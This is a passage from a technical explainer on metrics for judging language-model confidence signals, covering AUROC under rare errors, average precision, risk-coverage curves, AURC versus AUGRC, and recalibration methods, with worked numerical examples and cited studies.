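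An experiment by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that finer confidence ratings can be more useful. They had GPT-4.1-nano answer each question 16 times and weighted the votes by stated confidence. Accuracy was 73.1% with equal votes, 75.3% with three verbal labels and 78.3% with ratings from 0 to 10. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coarseness, because the labels counted as 1, 2 or 3 votes, so even an "uncertain" answer had a third of the maximum weight.

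### When few answers are wrong

AUROC doesn't change with the base rate as long as the score distributions for correct and wrong answers stay the same. Replacing every wrong answer with ten copies would multiply the wins, ties and losses by ten, so their shares wouldn't change. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing datasets, but a given AUROC can be far less useful when errors are rare.

Suppose a system flags answers for review when their confidence is below a cut-off, and this flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. If those rates stay the same, the precision of the flags (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) falls quickly as the model gets better.

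| Share of answers wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Precision | Error rate among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 320 | 60 | 84% | 12.9% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 0.5% |

As a two-level signal, the flag has an AUROC of 0.85 in every row. The pattern is easiest to see in odds:

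$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{0.80}{0.10}\times\frac{\text{share wrong}}{\text{share correct}}.$$

A flag raises the odds that an answer is wrong eightfold. If 40% of all answers are wrong, about 84% of flagged answers will be wrong, but if only 2% are wrong, that share falls to about 14%. For half of the flagged answers to be wrong at the 2% error rate, a flag would have to raise the odds 49-fold. A system that caught 80% of the errors could then flag only about 1.6% of the correct answers.

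The flags can still be useful at a precision of 14%. A reviewer who checks the 114 flagged answers finds 16 of the 20 errors, while checking 114 random answers would find about two. But there are also about six false alarms for every error found, which an AUROC of 0.85 does not show.

The base rate rarely changes alone. Easier questions or a stronger model also change the scores, and the remaining errors may be the ones the signal is worst at detecting. An AUROC from a benchmark where 40% of answers are wrong is therefore weak evidence about a deployment where 2% are wrong, even before considering precision.

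### Average precision

Average precision summarises the precision of the flags over all cut-offs. Start with the least confident answers and lower the standard for flagging step by step. At step $k$, let $P_k$ be the precision and $R_k$ the recall, which is the share of all wrong answers flagged so far. With $R_0 = 0$, average precision is

$$\text{AP} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k.$$

For latent confidence in the worked example, flagging the answers at 0.60 catches 42.5% of the errors with a precision of 0.85. Adding those at 0.90 brings recall to 87.5% and precision to 0.70, and flagging everything gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 0.40. The average precision is

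$$0.425 \times 0.85 + 0.450 \times 0.70 + 0.125 \times 0.40 = 0.726.$$

This calculation treats wrong answers as the positive class, the one the signal is meant to find. It can also treat correct answers as the positive class, starting from the most confident ones, and the results can be very different. The table shows both versions for the original example and for a model with 2% wrong answers but the same score distributions.

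| Signal | Share wrong | AUROC | AP, finding wrong answers | AP, finding correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 40% | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| Expressed | 40% | 0.583 | 0.460 | 0.643 |
| Latent | 40% | 0.844 | 0.726 | 0.848 |
| Constant | 2% | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.980 |
| Expressed | 2% | 0.583 | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Latent | 2% | 0.844 | 0.095 | 0.994 |

A constant signal has an average precision equal to the share of positives, so average precision is hard to interpret unless that share is reported too. When 2% of answers are wrong, all three signals have nearly perfect average precision for finding correct answers, but none has a high average precision for finding errors. AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive, provided that the scores are reversed along with the labels. For average precision, software usually treats the label 1 as positive, and in most confidence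 studies 1 means correct, so measuring how well a signal finds errors requires reversing both the labels and the scores.

Marashian and colleagues report both metrics for translation errors, which are rare. They compared the models' ratings of individual words and tokens with two signals from the output layer, the probability of each token and the entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. On average, most signals had an AUROC of about 0.53 to 0.62. Average precision for finding wrong tokens was only 0.06 to 0.09, and a constant signal would probably have scored about 0.05. (The F1 score of their random baseline, 0.04 for one model and 0.06 for the other, roughly equals the share of wrong tokens.)

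The two metrics can also disagree about which signal is better. For Llama3-70B's translations from English to Chinese, its numerical token ratings had a higher AUROC than entropy (0.68 versus 0.59) but a slightly lower average precision (0.07 versus 0.08). The ratings ordered the tokens better overall but were no better at putting the wrong ones first.

Ties can distort this metric too. Some programs join the points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines, often starting from a precision of 1 at a recall of 0. For finding wrong answers in the original example, this raises the score of latent confidence from 0.726 to 0.811, expressed confidence from 0.460 to 0.590, and a constant signal from 0.40 to 0.70. The constant signal then scores higher than expressed confidence, because the line passes through combinations of precision and recall that no cut-off can achieve. The formula above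 avoids this problem.

The problem is relevant to a surprising result in Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues' *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026). They collected 347,496 answers with reasoning from six models, trained confidence estimators on ten datasets and tested them on six others. The table compares stated confidence with one of the best estimators based on hidden states and with a classifier based on the reasoning text.

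| Estimator | ECE | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.279 | 0.603 | 0.696 |
| Hidden states | 0.154 | 0.659 | 0.664 |
| Text of the reasoning | 0.160 | 0.672 | 0.680 |

Stated confidence has the worst ECE and AUROC of the three but the best area under the precision-recall curve. Khanmohammadi and colleagues suggest that it is good at identifying some correct answers with high confidence. This is possible, since correct answers were the positive class, but for the same reason the result isn't evidence that stated confidence is good at finding errors. The lead is also small next to standard deviations of about 0.1, and ties could have inflated the figure for stated confidence if the area was calculated by joining points on the curve with straight lines.

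### The number of errors and the standard error

Rare errors also make AUROC itself uncertain. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error. With $A$ for the AUROC,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random correct answers both score higher than a random wrong one, and $Q_2$ is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than two random wrong ones. Both can be estimated from the data. For planning a study, there is a shortcut that assumes a particular shape for the score distributions:

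$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

For 1,000 answers with 20 errors and an AUROC of 0.75, the shortcut gives $Q_1 = 0.600$, $Q_2 = 0.643$ and a standard error of 0.044. If the scores are reversed so that the wrong answers are treated as the higher-scoring class, the standard error is 0.064. The difference comes from the shape assumed for the score distributions, so a sensible estimate of the standard error is roughly 0.04 to 0.06. A 95% interval would run from about 0.66 to 0.84 with the smaller standard error, or from 0.63 to 0.87 with the larger.

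With 400 errors among the 1,000 answers, the standard error would be only about 0.015. Adding correct answers hardly helps when errors are scarce. With 20 errors, even unlimited correct answers would only reduce the lower estimate from 0.044 to 0.043. Reaching a standard error of 0.02 takes about 100 to 200 errors, or 5,000 to 10,000 answers from a model that is wrong 2% of the time. A study should therefore report the number of errors as well as the number of answers.

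Comparing two signals on the same answers can reduce the uncertainty. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) accounts for the correlation $r$ between the two AUROC estimates:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}.$$

If both AUROC estimates have a standard error of 0.05, their difference has a standard error of 0.071 if they are uncorrelated and 0.050 if their correlation is 0.5. A paired bootstrap accounts for this correlation without a formula. But latent and expressed confidence may be weakly related, as they were in Ghosh and colleagues' data before recalibration, and pairing then barely reduces the standard error. With 20 incorrect answers, a difference of 0.10 between the two signals could easily be due to chance.

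In the worked example, which has 400 errors, the standard errors are about 0.013 for expressed confidence and 0.012 for latent confidence, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap of 0.260.

### Signals that swap places between metrics

Torrielli and colleagues found that the written number had the worst ECE and the worst AUROC of the methods they compared on all four oracles, so it ranks last whichever of the two metrics is used. The result held when they resampled whole secret words to account for sampling error, so it doesn't depend on a few easy or hard words.

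It does for two of the other signals, the token probability of the answer and the agreement among 20 samples. The table shows them at a temperature of 1.0.

| Oracle | ECE, token probability | ECE, agreement | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.057 | 0.840 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.835 | 0.851 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.037 | 0.177 | 0.666 | 0.724 |
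| Gemma-3-27B | 0.151 | 0.134 | 0.905 | 0.887 |

On every oracle, the signal with the better ECE has the worse AUROC, but not all of these differences are reliable. The published standard errors are 0.004 to 0.005 for ECE and 0.004 to 0.008 for AUROC. If the estimates are treated as independent, the AUROC differences for the two Qwen oracles are less than twice their standard errors. Only Gemma-2-9B shows a large difference on both metrics.

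Even these standard errors are probably too small, because they treat the 6,000 samples as independent although there are only 20 secret words. The two signals also sometimes score different answers, because one scores the oracle's most probable reply and the other its most frequent one. The pattern appears on all four oracles at temperatures 1.0 and 1.5 but on only three at 0.7 and 1.3. For Qwen3.6-27B, agreement has the better ECE and the worse AUROC at 1.5, and the reverse is true at 1.0. The study is good evidence that the two metrics can favour different signals, but not that either signal generally ranks answers better.

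Zhang and colleagues found a related divergence in their 30 models. They did not compute AUROC, but they reported the ECE of stated confidence and its correlation with token probability across questions. The average correlation was 0.172 for instruction-tuned models and 0.118 for base models, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). The instruction-tuned models had a clearly worse ECE, at 0.287 against 0.191 for the base models.

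The spread of the stated values helps explain such results. Across models, tasks and prompts, a wider spread went with a higher correlation, but also with a larger distance between stated confidence and token probability. When nearly all stated values are the same, they can't reflect differences between questions. A wider spread makes this possible, but the values may still be far too high.

Expressed confidence can correlate with token probability without discriminating between right and wrong answers, because both signals can be high on the same wrong answers. On one task, which asked for the humorous misspelling of a film title or band name, the models had low accuracy but a relatively high correlation between the two signals. The study therefore supports the distinction between the order of confidence scores and their values only indirectly.

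Its comparison of two model generations shows that ECE alone can miss a change in stated confidence. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the average correlation fell from 0.340 to 0.218, while ECE barely moved, from 0.144 to 0.151. In the 14-billion-parameter base models, the standard deviation of the 0-to-10 ratings dropped from 1.23 to 0.71.

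## Accuracy at coverage and the risk-coverage curve

If a system may decline to answer, the most direct way to judge a confidence signal is to see how accurate the remaining answers are. Researchers call this setting selective prediction. The idea goes back at least to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to deep neural networks. Their selective classifier accepts an answer if its confidence reaches a cut-off, and otherwise returns "don't know". If it accepts $k$ of $n$ answers and $e$ of those are wrong, then

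$$\text{coverage} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{e}{k}.$$

Accuracy at coverage is the fraction of answers that are correct when only the most confident share is kept. It equals 1 minus the selective risk. Like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the confidence scores.

| Coverage | Latent | Expressed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.900 | 0.650* |
| 80% | 0.713 | 0.650 |
| 90% | 0.650* | 0.622* |
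| 100% | 0.600 | 0.600 |

These are the accuracies in the worked example. An asterisk marks accuracies where the coverage splits a group of tied answers, which are calculated assuming a random order within the group.

At 50% coverage, accuracy is 25 percentage points higher with latent confidence than with expressed confidence, and at 80% it is about six points higher. The two curves must meet at 100%, because confidence plays no part when the system answers every question. If two published curves end at different accuracies, the comparison mixes different sets of answers.

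### Coverages that a signal can't reach

Expressed confidence has only two values in the example, so it allows only two useful cut-offs. A cut-off of 0.65 keeps 800 answers and a cut-off of 0.40 keeps all 1,000. To reach 50% coverage, the system would have to pick 500 of the 800 answers at 0.65 by some other rule.

Breaking ties at random gives an average accuracy of 0.65, with a standard deviation of about 0.013 across draws. Breaking them by row order is as risky here as it is for AUROC. Accuracy at 50% coverage is 1.00 if the file lists correct answers first and 0.44 if it lists wrong answers first. The latent signal avoids this problem at 50% coverage because exactly 500 answers score 0.99.

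There is no need to shuffle the answers to get the random-order value. Suppose $k$ answers score above the tied group, $s$ of them are correct, and a share $q$ of the tied group is correct. Keeping $m$ answers in total, with the last ones coming from the tied group, gives an expected accuracy of

$$\frac{s + (m-k)\,q}{m}.$$

For expressed confidence at 90% coverage, the expected accuracy under random tie-breaking is $(520 + 100 \times 0.40)/900 = 0.622$. A paper should first list the coverages that each signal can reach with a cut-off, along with the accuracy at each. It can then use the formula for other coverages, as long as it labels those values as expectations.

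The lowest coverage a signal can reach is informative. In Dai and Wang's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated the maximum confidence of 100 on about two-thirds of the questions, so no cut-off on that signal can select a smaller group, even if the user needs higher accuracy.

The same limitation affects how to read the 25-point gap in the example. Nobody would run the expressed signal at 50% coverage, because the system would discard 300 answers at random and gain no accuracy. At 80%, which both signals can reach, the gap is much smaller. However, a comparison restricted to shared coverages would leave out that the system can use the latent signal to answer half the questions with 90% accuracy.

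Low coverages also leave few answers to measure. With 1,000 answers, the accuracy at 1% coverage depends on ten of them, and one wrong label changes it by ten percentage points.

### Coverage at a fixed risk

A user can also start by setting the error rate they will tolerate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes the bounded-abstention model, which fixes a minimum coverage and minimizes risk, from the bounded-improvement model, which fixes a maximum risk and maximizes coverage. In the worked example, if we use only cut-offs that keep tied answers together, the bounded-improvement model gives these coverages.

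| Highest acceptable risk | Latent | Expressed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0% |
| 30% | 80% | 0% |
| 35% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% |

When a signal is coarse, a small change in the risk limit can cause a large change in coverage. Expressed confidence goes from no coverage to 80% when the limit rises from 34% to 35%. At a limit of 35%, the two signals look equally good on this metric, although the accepted answers have a risk of 28.8% with the latent signal and 35% with the expressed one. It therefore helps to report each signal's actual risk alongside its coverage.

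Coverage at a fixed risk is also easy to overstate. If a researcher chooses the threshold with the highest coverage at a risk of at most 10%, and reports the result on the same answers, they will tend to pick a threshold whose risk was low in that sample by chance. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, therefore checks the risk at the chosen threshold on held-out data.

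Geifman and El-Yaniv go further and give a guarantee. For $e$ errors among $k$ accepted answers, their method solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{k}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{k-j} = \delta$$

for $b$. If the true risk were $b$, a sample with so few errors would have a probability of only $\delta$. The true risk is therefore below $b$ with a confidence of $1-\delta$. The method looks for the largest coverage at which $b$ stays within the limit, using a binary search over the sorted answers. Because it tries about $\log_2 n$ cut-offs, it divides $\delta$ by that number.

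Of the 500 answers ranked highest by the latent signal, 50 are wrong. From this, we can be 95% confident only that the true risk is below about 12.5%, or about 14% after correcting for ten cut-offs. The coverage of 50% at 10% risk therefore describes only the sample, and guaranteeing a risk of 10% would require a stricter cut-off or many more labelled answers.

With enough data, guaranteeing a risk limit can require only slightly more abstention than meeting the same limit without a guarantee. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv chose the cut-off from about 5,000 images and asked for a risk of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence. On the other 5,000 images, the classifier answered 78.6% and got 0.92% of those wrong.

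### Curves that cross

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. If one signal has the lower curve everywhere, it is the better choice. If the curves cross, the better signal depends on the coverage, and AUROC may favour the one that is worse at the coverage the system uses.

Suppose that two new signals, P and Q, score the same 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct.

| Group of answers | Correct under P | Correct under Q |
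|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Next 500 | 440 | Tied with the rest |
| Last 400 | 80 | Tied with the rest |

Under Q, the remaining 900 answers all have the same score, and 500 of them are correct. The AUROC is 0.825 for P and 0.583 for Q.

| Coverage | Accuracy with P | Accuracy with Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.87 | 0.63 (random order) |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The curves cross at about 16% coverage, with Q more accurate below that point and P more accurate above it. P has a much higher AUROC because it separates most correct answers from most wrong ones. Q separates only 100 correct answers from the rest, but there are no wrong answers among them. A system that answers only when it is nearly certain should therefore use Q, despite its poor AUROC.

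Published comparisons often leave out the information needed to notice this. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026) surveyed uncertainty methods for language models and found 146 papers that tested them against correctness. Of these, 81 reported only ranking metrics such as AUROC.

Results in Shi, Zhang and colleagues' *LProp* (2026) show a crossing in real data. *LProp* studies language-model agents that pass intermediate answers to later steps. Two of the methods it compares are AUQ, which keeps the model's confidence and explanations in memory, and UProp, which samples alternative decisions. The table shows both methods' results with Qwen3-8B on BoolQ's yes/no questions.

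| Method | AUROC | Accuracy at 80% coverage | At 70% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UProp | 0.558 | 0.816 | 0.814 | 0.808 |
| AUQ | 0.704 | 0.799 | 0.816 | 0.849 |

UProp is ahead at 80% coverage, but AUQ is clearly ahead at 50%. The methods also produce different answers, and UProp's are better overall, with an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the reference answer) of 0.787 against AUQ's 0.748. UProp's lead at high coverage probably comes from its better answers, so this crossing is weaker evidence about the confidence signals than the crossing between P and Q.

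Abstention can lower accuracy when the least confident answers are right more often than the most confident ones. This happened with AUQ for Mistral-7B on the same questions, where AUROC was 0.419 and accuracy fell from 0.669 at 80% coverage to 0.627 at 50%.

Shi and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which every signal scored the same fixed answers. Their estimator, which uses hidden states and generation statistics, had the best AUROC, the best Brier score and the highest accuracy at 70% coverage in all three settings. When one signal is better throughout, the choice of ranking metric matters little. But the competing signals were based on token probabilities and the variety of sampled answers, so the experiment did not compare the estimator with expressed confidence.

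### The area under the risk-coverage curve

A researcher who doesn't know the final coverage may want one number for the whole curve. The usual choice is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all coverages:

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 R(c)\,dc,$$

where $R(c)$ is the selective risk at coverage $c$. Lower values are better. A signal that is unrelated to correctness has an AURC equal to the overall error rate, 0.40 in the worked example.

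Even a perfect ranking doesn't reach zero, because the system must accept the wrong answers as coverage approaches 100%. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, calculate this minimum. With an overall error rate $r$, a perfect ranking has no risk until coverage reaches $1-r$, and its AURC is approximately

$$\int_0^r \frac{x}{1-r+x}\,dx = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

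For $r = 0.40$, the minimum AURC is 0.094. Geifman and colleagues subtract the minimum from AURC to obtain the excess AURC (E-AURC), which is zero for a perfect ranking.

Their definition assumes that no two answers have the same score. With ties, there are at least two ways to compute AURC. One averages over the possible orders of the tied answers. The other accepts each tied group as a whole and assigns the resulting risk to every answer in it. The table shows both values for the signals discussed so far.

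| Signal | AUROC | AURC, random order | AURC, whole groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 0.844 | 0.182 | 0.216 |
| Expressed | 0.583 | 0.355 | 0.360 |
| P | 0.825 | 0.210 | 0.247 |
| Q | 0.583 | 0.298 | 0.360 |

Latent confidence has about half the AURC of expressed confidence under the first rule, and its advantage remains large under the second. But Q and expressed confidence differ clearly under the first rule and are tied under the second. The two rules give the same result for a probe whose scores are all different, so the choice of rule mainly affects expressed confidence. Papers that report AURC for expressed confidence should specify which rule they used.

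### The dispute over AURC

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that AURC should replace AUROC when the signals come from different models. They took an image classifier that was right on 95.3% of 10,000 test images, changed some of its least confident correct answers to wrong ones, and left everything else the same. No altered version is better than the original at any cut-off, so a sensible metric should give the altered versions worse scores.

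| Correct answers made wrong | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC (in percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.605 |

AUROC improves as the classifier gets worse, because the new errors all have low confidence and are easy to tell from correct answers. AURC gets worse, as it should. E-AURC wrongly improves, as AUROC does, falling from 0.326 to 0.301 between the first and last rows when calculated with the formula for the minimum AURC.

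Ding and colleagues also state a theorem that, for models with equal accuracy, one signal's ROC curve is at least as good as another's everywhere if and only if the same is true of its risk-coverage curve. They conclude that AURC agrees with AUROC when the underlying model stays the same. However, the theorem covers only curves that don't cross. When the curves cross, AURC and AUROC can rank the signals differently.

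For example, suppose two signals rank the same 20 answers without ties, and four of the answers are wrong.

| Signal | Ranks of the wrong answers | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 18, 19, 20 | 0.750 | 0.195 |
| B | 11, 13, 15, 17 | 0.719 | 0.086 |

Signal A has the better AUROC but more than twice the AURC. Almost all of its AURC comes from the wrong answer at the top of the ranking.

The weight that AURC gives to each error explains this. Take a wrong answer with a share $u$ of all answers above it. It counts at every coverage $c$ from $u$ to 1, and its share of the accepted answers is proportional to $1/c$. Averaged over all coverages, its weight is

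$$\int_u^1 \frac{dc}{c} = -\ln u.$$

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) derive this weight in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* and show that it averages 1 over all positions. AURC is therefore the error rate with the errors reweighted by rank. An error 1% of the way down the ranking has a weight of 4.6, compared with 0.69 for one halfway down and 0.11 for one 90% of the way down.

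Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this emphasis excessive. They require that a metric improve whenever accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same, but AURC fails this test. In their toy example with 20 answers, one signal has lower accuracy and lower AUROC than another but a better AURC.

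They found the same problem with real classifiers on CIFAR-10. One method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than its competitor, yet its AURC was worse. Of its 446 errors, four very confident ones caused the first peaks in its risk curve. The images with the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may magnify labeling mistakes.

By a rough calculation, an error on the most confident of 10,000 answers adds about 0.001 to AURC. The original classifier in Ding and colleagues' experiment had an AURC of 0.0044, so a single wrong label could raise it by more than a fifth. Language-model benchmarks face the same risk, because an automatic grader can mark correct answers wrong, as in Ghosh and colleagues' audit, and a good confidence signal would give those answers high confidence.

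### AUGRC and its link to AUROC

Traub and colleagues trace the problem to selective risk, which is an error rate among accepted answers only. They accept it for a system with a fixed cut-off, where a user wants to know the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. For an average over cut-offs, they replace it with generalised risk, the share of all answers that are both accepted and wrong:

$$G(c) = c\,R(c).$$

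The AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage. For latent confidence at 50% coverage, 50 of the 500 accepted answers are wrong, so selective risk is 0.10 (50/500) and generalised risk is 0.05 (50/1,000). Generalised risk never falls as coverage grows, and a single confident error doesn't cause a peak at low coverage, as it can with selective risk.

AUGRC has a simple formula. Picking a coverage at random is equivalent to picking a random answer and using its score as the cut-off. AUGRC is therefore the probability that another random answer is wrong and scores higher than the cut-off answer, with ties counting half. Let $a$ be the accuracy at full coverage. A wrong answer can score higher than the cut-off answer in two ways.

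- Both answers are wrong, which has probability $(1-a)^2$. Either is equally likely to have the higher score, so this case contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$.
- The cut-off answer is correct and the other is wrong, which has probability $a(1-a)$. The wrong answer scores higher with probability $1-\text{AUROC}$, so this case contributes $(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)$.

Adding the two gives

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

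(Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the probability that two random answers are both wrong, or that one is wrong and scores above the correct one. That probability is twice the AUGRC.)

In the worked example, $a(1-a)$ is 0.24 and the last term is 0.08. The AUGRC is $0.156 \times 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.118$ for latent confidence and 0.180 for expressed confidence. It would be 0.200 for a constant signal and 0.080 for a perfect ranking.

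When two signals score the same answers, $a$ is the same for both. AUGRC then decreases linearly as AUROC rises, so the two metrics always rank the signals in the same order. In the worked example, a gain of 0.01 in AUROC lowers AUGRC by 0.0024. Expressed confidence and Q have the same AUROC and therefore the same AUGRC, although their AURC can differ by 0.057. Signal A has a slightly better AUGRC than signal B (0.060 versus 0.065), as well as a slightly better AUROC.

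AUGRC therefore ranks latent and expressed confidence the same way as AUROC when the answers are identical. It becomes useful if the answers differ, for example because asking for a confidence changed the model's reply. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the formula gives an AUGRC of 0.0039 for the original classifier and 0.0043 for the version with 300 extra errors. Lower is better, so AUGRC correctly rates the second version as worse, which AUROC failed to do, and it doesn't depend so heavily on the most confident errors.

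The choice between AURC and AUGRC can affect which method looks best. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence signals on six image datasets, and the top three differed between the two metrics on five of them. On CIFAR-10, the method with the four confident errors ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC.

AURC and AUGRC are both valid, but they average different quantities. AURC averages the error rate among the answers a user receives, so a confident error matters more when the system gives few answers. AUGRC averages the number of wrong answers given per question asked, so an error counts the same at every coverage that includes it. AURC is the more natural choice if a user judges each answer on its own and the labels for the most confident answers are reliable. AUGRC is safer with noisy labels or few answers.

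Neither area can replace the curve when two signals' curves cross. P has the lower AURC and the lower AUGRC, but Q is better at 10% coverage. Traub and colleagues suggest computing a partial AUGRC that leaves out any irrelevant coverages. Up to 10% coverage, this partial area is 0 for Q and 0.001 for P, which correctly favours Q.

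## Recalibrating both signals before comparing them

A probe is trained on answers marked right or wrong, which pushes its scores towards the observed success rate. Most models get no comparable feedback on the confidence they state. A raw gap in ECE or Brier score can therefore arise because one signal carries more information about correctness, or only because training on labels has put its scores on the right scale. Recalibration separates these explanations by rescaling both signals using the same data. The researcher sets aside some labelled answers and uses them to fit a map from raw scores to probabilities for each signal.

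The asymmetry varies between studies. Some training methods score the stated confidence directly. Sarfati and colleagues describe one that adds a Brier score to the reward for a correct answer, so it penalizes confident errors more than cautious ones. Training a probe on labels also doesn't guarantee that it will be calibrated. On their 8-billion-parameter forecaster, probes that weighted tokens by learned attention separated right from wrong forecasts well but stayed overconfident. For the comparison with stated confidence, the researchers used another design that separated forecasts equally well and was much better calibrated.

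### Three ways to fit the map

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling usually work on the log-odds of a confidence value $c$, which are $z = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant $T$ and converts the result back to a probability, $\sigma(z/T)$. A temperature above 1 pulls every value towards 0.5. Platt scaling adds a shift:

$$p = \sigma(az + b).$$

Researchers usually fit the constants in both methods by maximizing the likelihood of the observed labels. A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so they must cap it just below 100% or use $c$ instead of $z$.

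Isotonic regression fits the map $f$ that minimizes the squared error $\sum_i (f(c_i)-y_i)^2$, requiring only that $f$ never falls as confidence rises and assuming no particular curve. It starts with the share of correct answers at each distinct score. If a score has a higher share than the next score up, the method merges the two groups and gives both their combined share, repeating until no such pair is left.

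The table shows the results of applying each method to latent confidence in the worked example. Each method is fitted and scored on the same 1,000 answers, so these results are the best it could achieve.

| Method | 0.99 becomes | 0.90 becomes | 0.60 becomes | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.285 | 0.262 | 0.844 |
| Temperature | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.201 | 0.197 | 0.844 |
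| Platt | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.022 | 0.143 | 0.844 |
| Isotonic | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.1425 | 0.844 |

Temperature scaling does badly because it can't move a value across 0.5. All three latent scores are above 0.5, but two of the groups are wrong more often than right. Platt scaling comes close to a perfect fit with $a = 0.98$ and $b = -2.41$. The latent scores are therefore spaced about correctly in log-odds, and nearly all of their error is a constant shift.

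This kind of shift can arise when a probe is used on harder questions. If correct and wrong answers each keep the same distribution of scores, a change in the base rate shifts the log-odds of being correct by the same amount at every score. A probe trained where 94% of answers were correct would then overestimate the log-odds by about 2.3 on a set where 60% were correct.

None of these methods changes expressed confidence in the example, because it already matches the observed accuracy. Its ECE stays at 0 and its Brier score at 0.230. Before recalibration, expressed confidence was better on both metrics. After isotonic regression, the two signals tie on ECE, and latent confidence has a much better Brier score, at 0.1425.

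Once both signals are well calibrated, both have an ECE near zero, so ECE barely distinguishes them. The reliability term of the Brier score is also near zero, so any remaining gap in the Brier score is a gap in resolution. The Brier score then reflects the advantage that AUROC already showed before recalibration.

### Keeping the fitting answers separate

A fair comparison needs three sets of questions: one to train the probe, one to fit both recalibration maps, and one for testing. If the probe's map were fitted on the probe's training answers, it would leave the probe overconfident on new answers, because the probe's scores separate right from wrong unusually well on answers whose labels it was trained on.

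The fitted map has errors of its own. If the map in the worked example is fitted on another 1,000 answers with the same groups, the observed shares differ between the two samples by chance, so the expected ECE after isotonic regression is about 0.023 for each signal instead of 0. For expressed confidence, this is slightly worse than the roughly 0.016 expected from leaving the values alone. The extra Brier error is only about 0.0005 for each signal, but it would be about 0.005 with 100 fitting answers.

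Small samples are a bigger problem when isotonic regression is fitted to continuous probe scores, because nearly every answer starts as its own group. If the ten highest-scoring answers in the fitting set happen to be correct, any new answer that scores in their range gets a confidence of 100%. Platt scaling is less prone to this because it estimates only two constants, but it can't correct an error that its curve doesn't fit. A researcher should choose the method before seeing the test results and use it for both signals.

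### When AUROC survives recalibration

Only strictly increasing maps are guaranteed to leave AUROC unchanged. Temperature scaling of a single confidence value is one, and so is Platt scaling if $a$ is positive. If $a$ is negative, Platt scaling reverses the order, and AUROC becomes 1 minus its old value. In Torrielli and colleagues' study, for example, one oracle's written confidence had an AUROC of 0.404, which a Platt fit with a negative slope would turn into 0.596. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order, so it would flatten much of such a signal into ties.

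Isotonic regression can create ties even in a good signal, because it merges neighbouring groups. Take four groups of 100 fitting answers each.

| Raw score | Correct out of 100 | Value after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 50 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 80 | 0.80 |

On these answers, AUROC rises from 0.713 to 0.726 because the merger ties two groups that were in the wrong order. Isotonic regression can never lower AUROC on the answers used for fitting, but it can on new ones. Suppose the dip at 0.80 was due to chance, and the groups have 20, 45, 55 and 80 correct answers in the test set. The raw scores would then have an AUROC of 0.738 and the recalibrated ones 0.725. The ties also remove possible cut-offs, so the system can no longer keep the answers at 0.80 while dropping those at 0.70.

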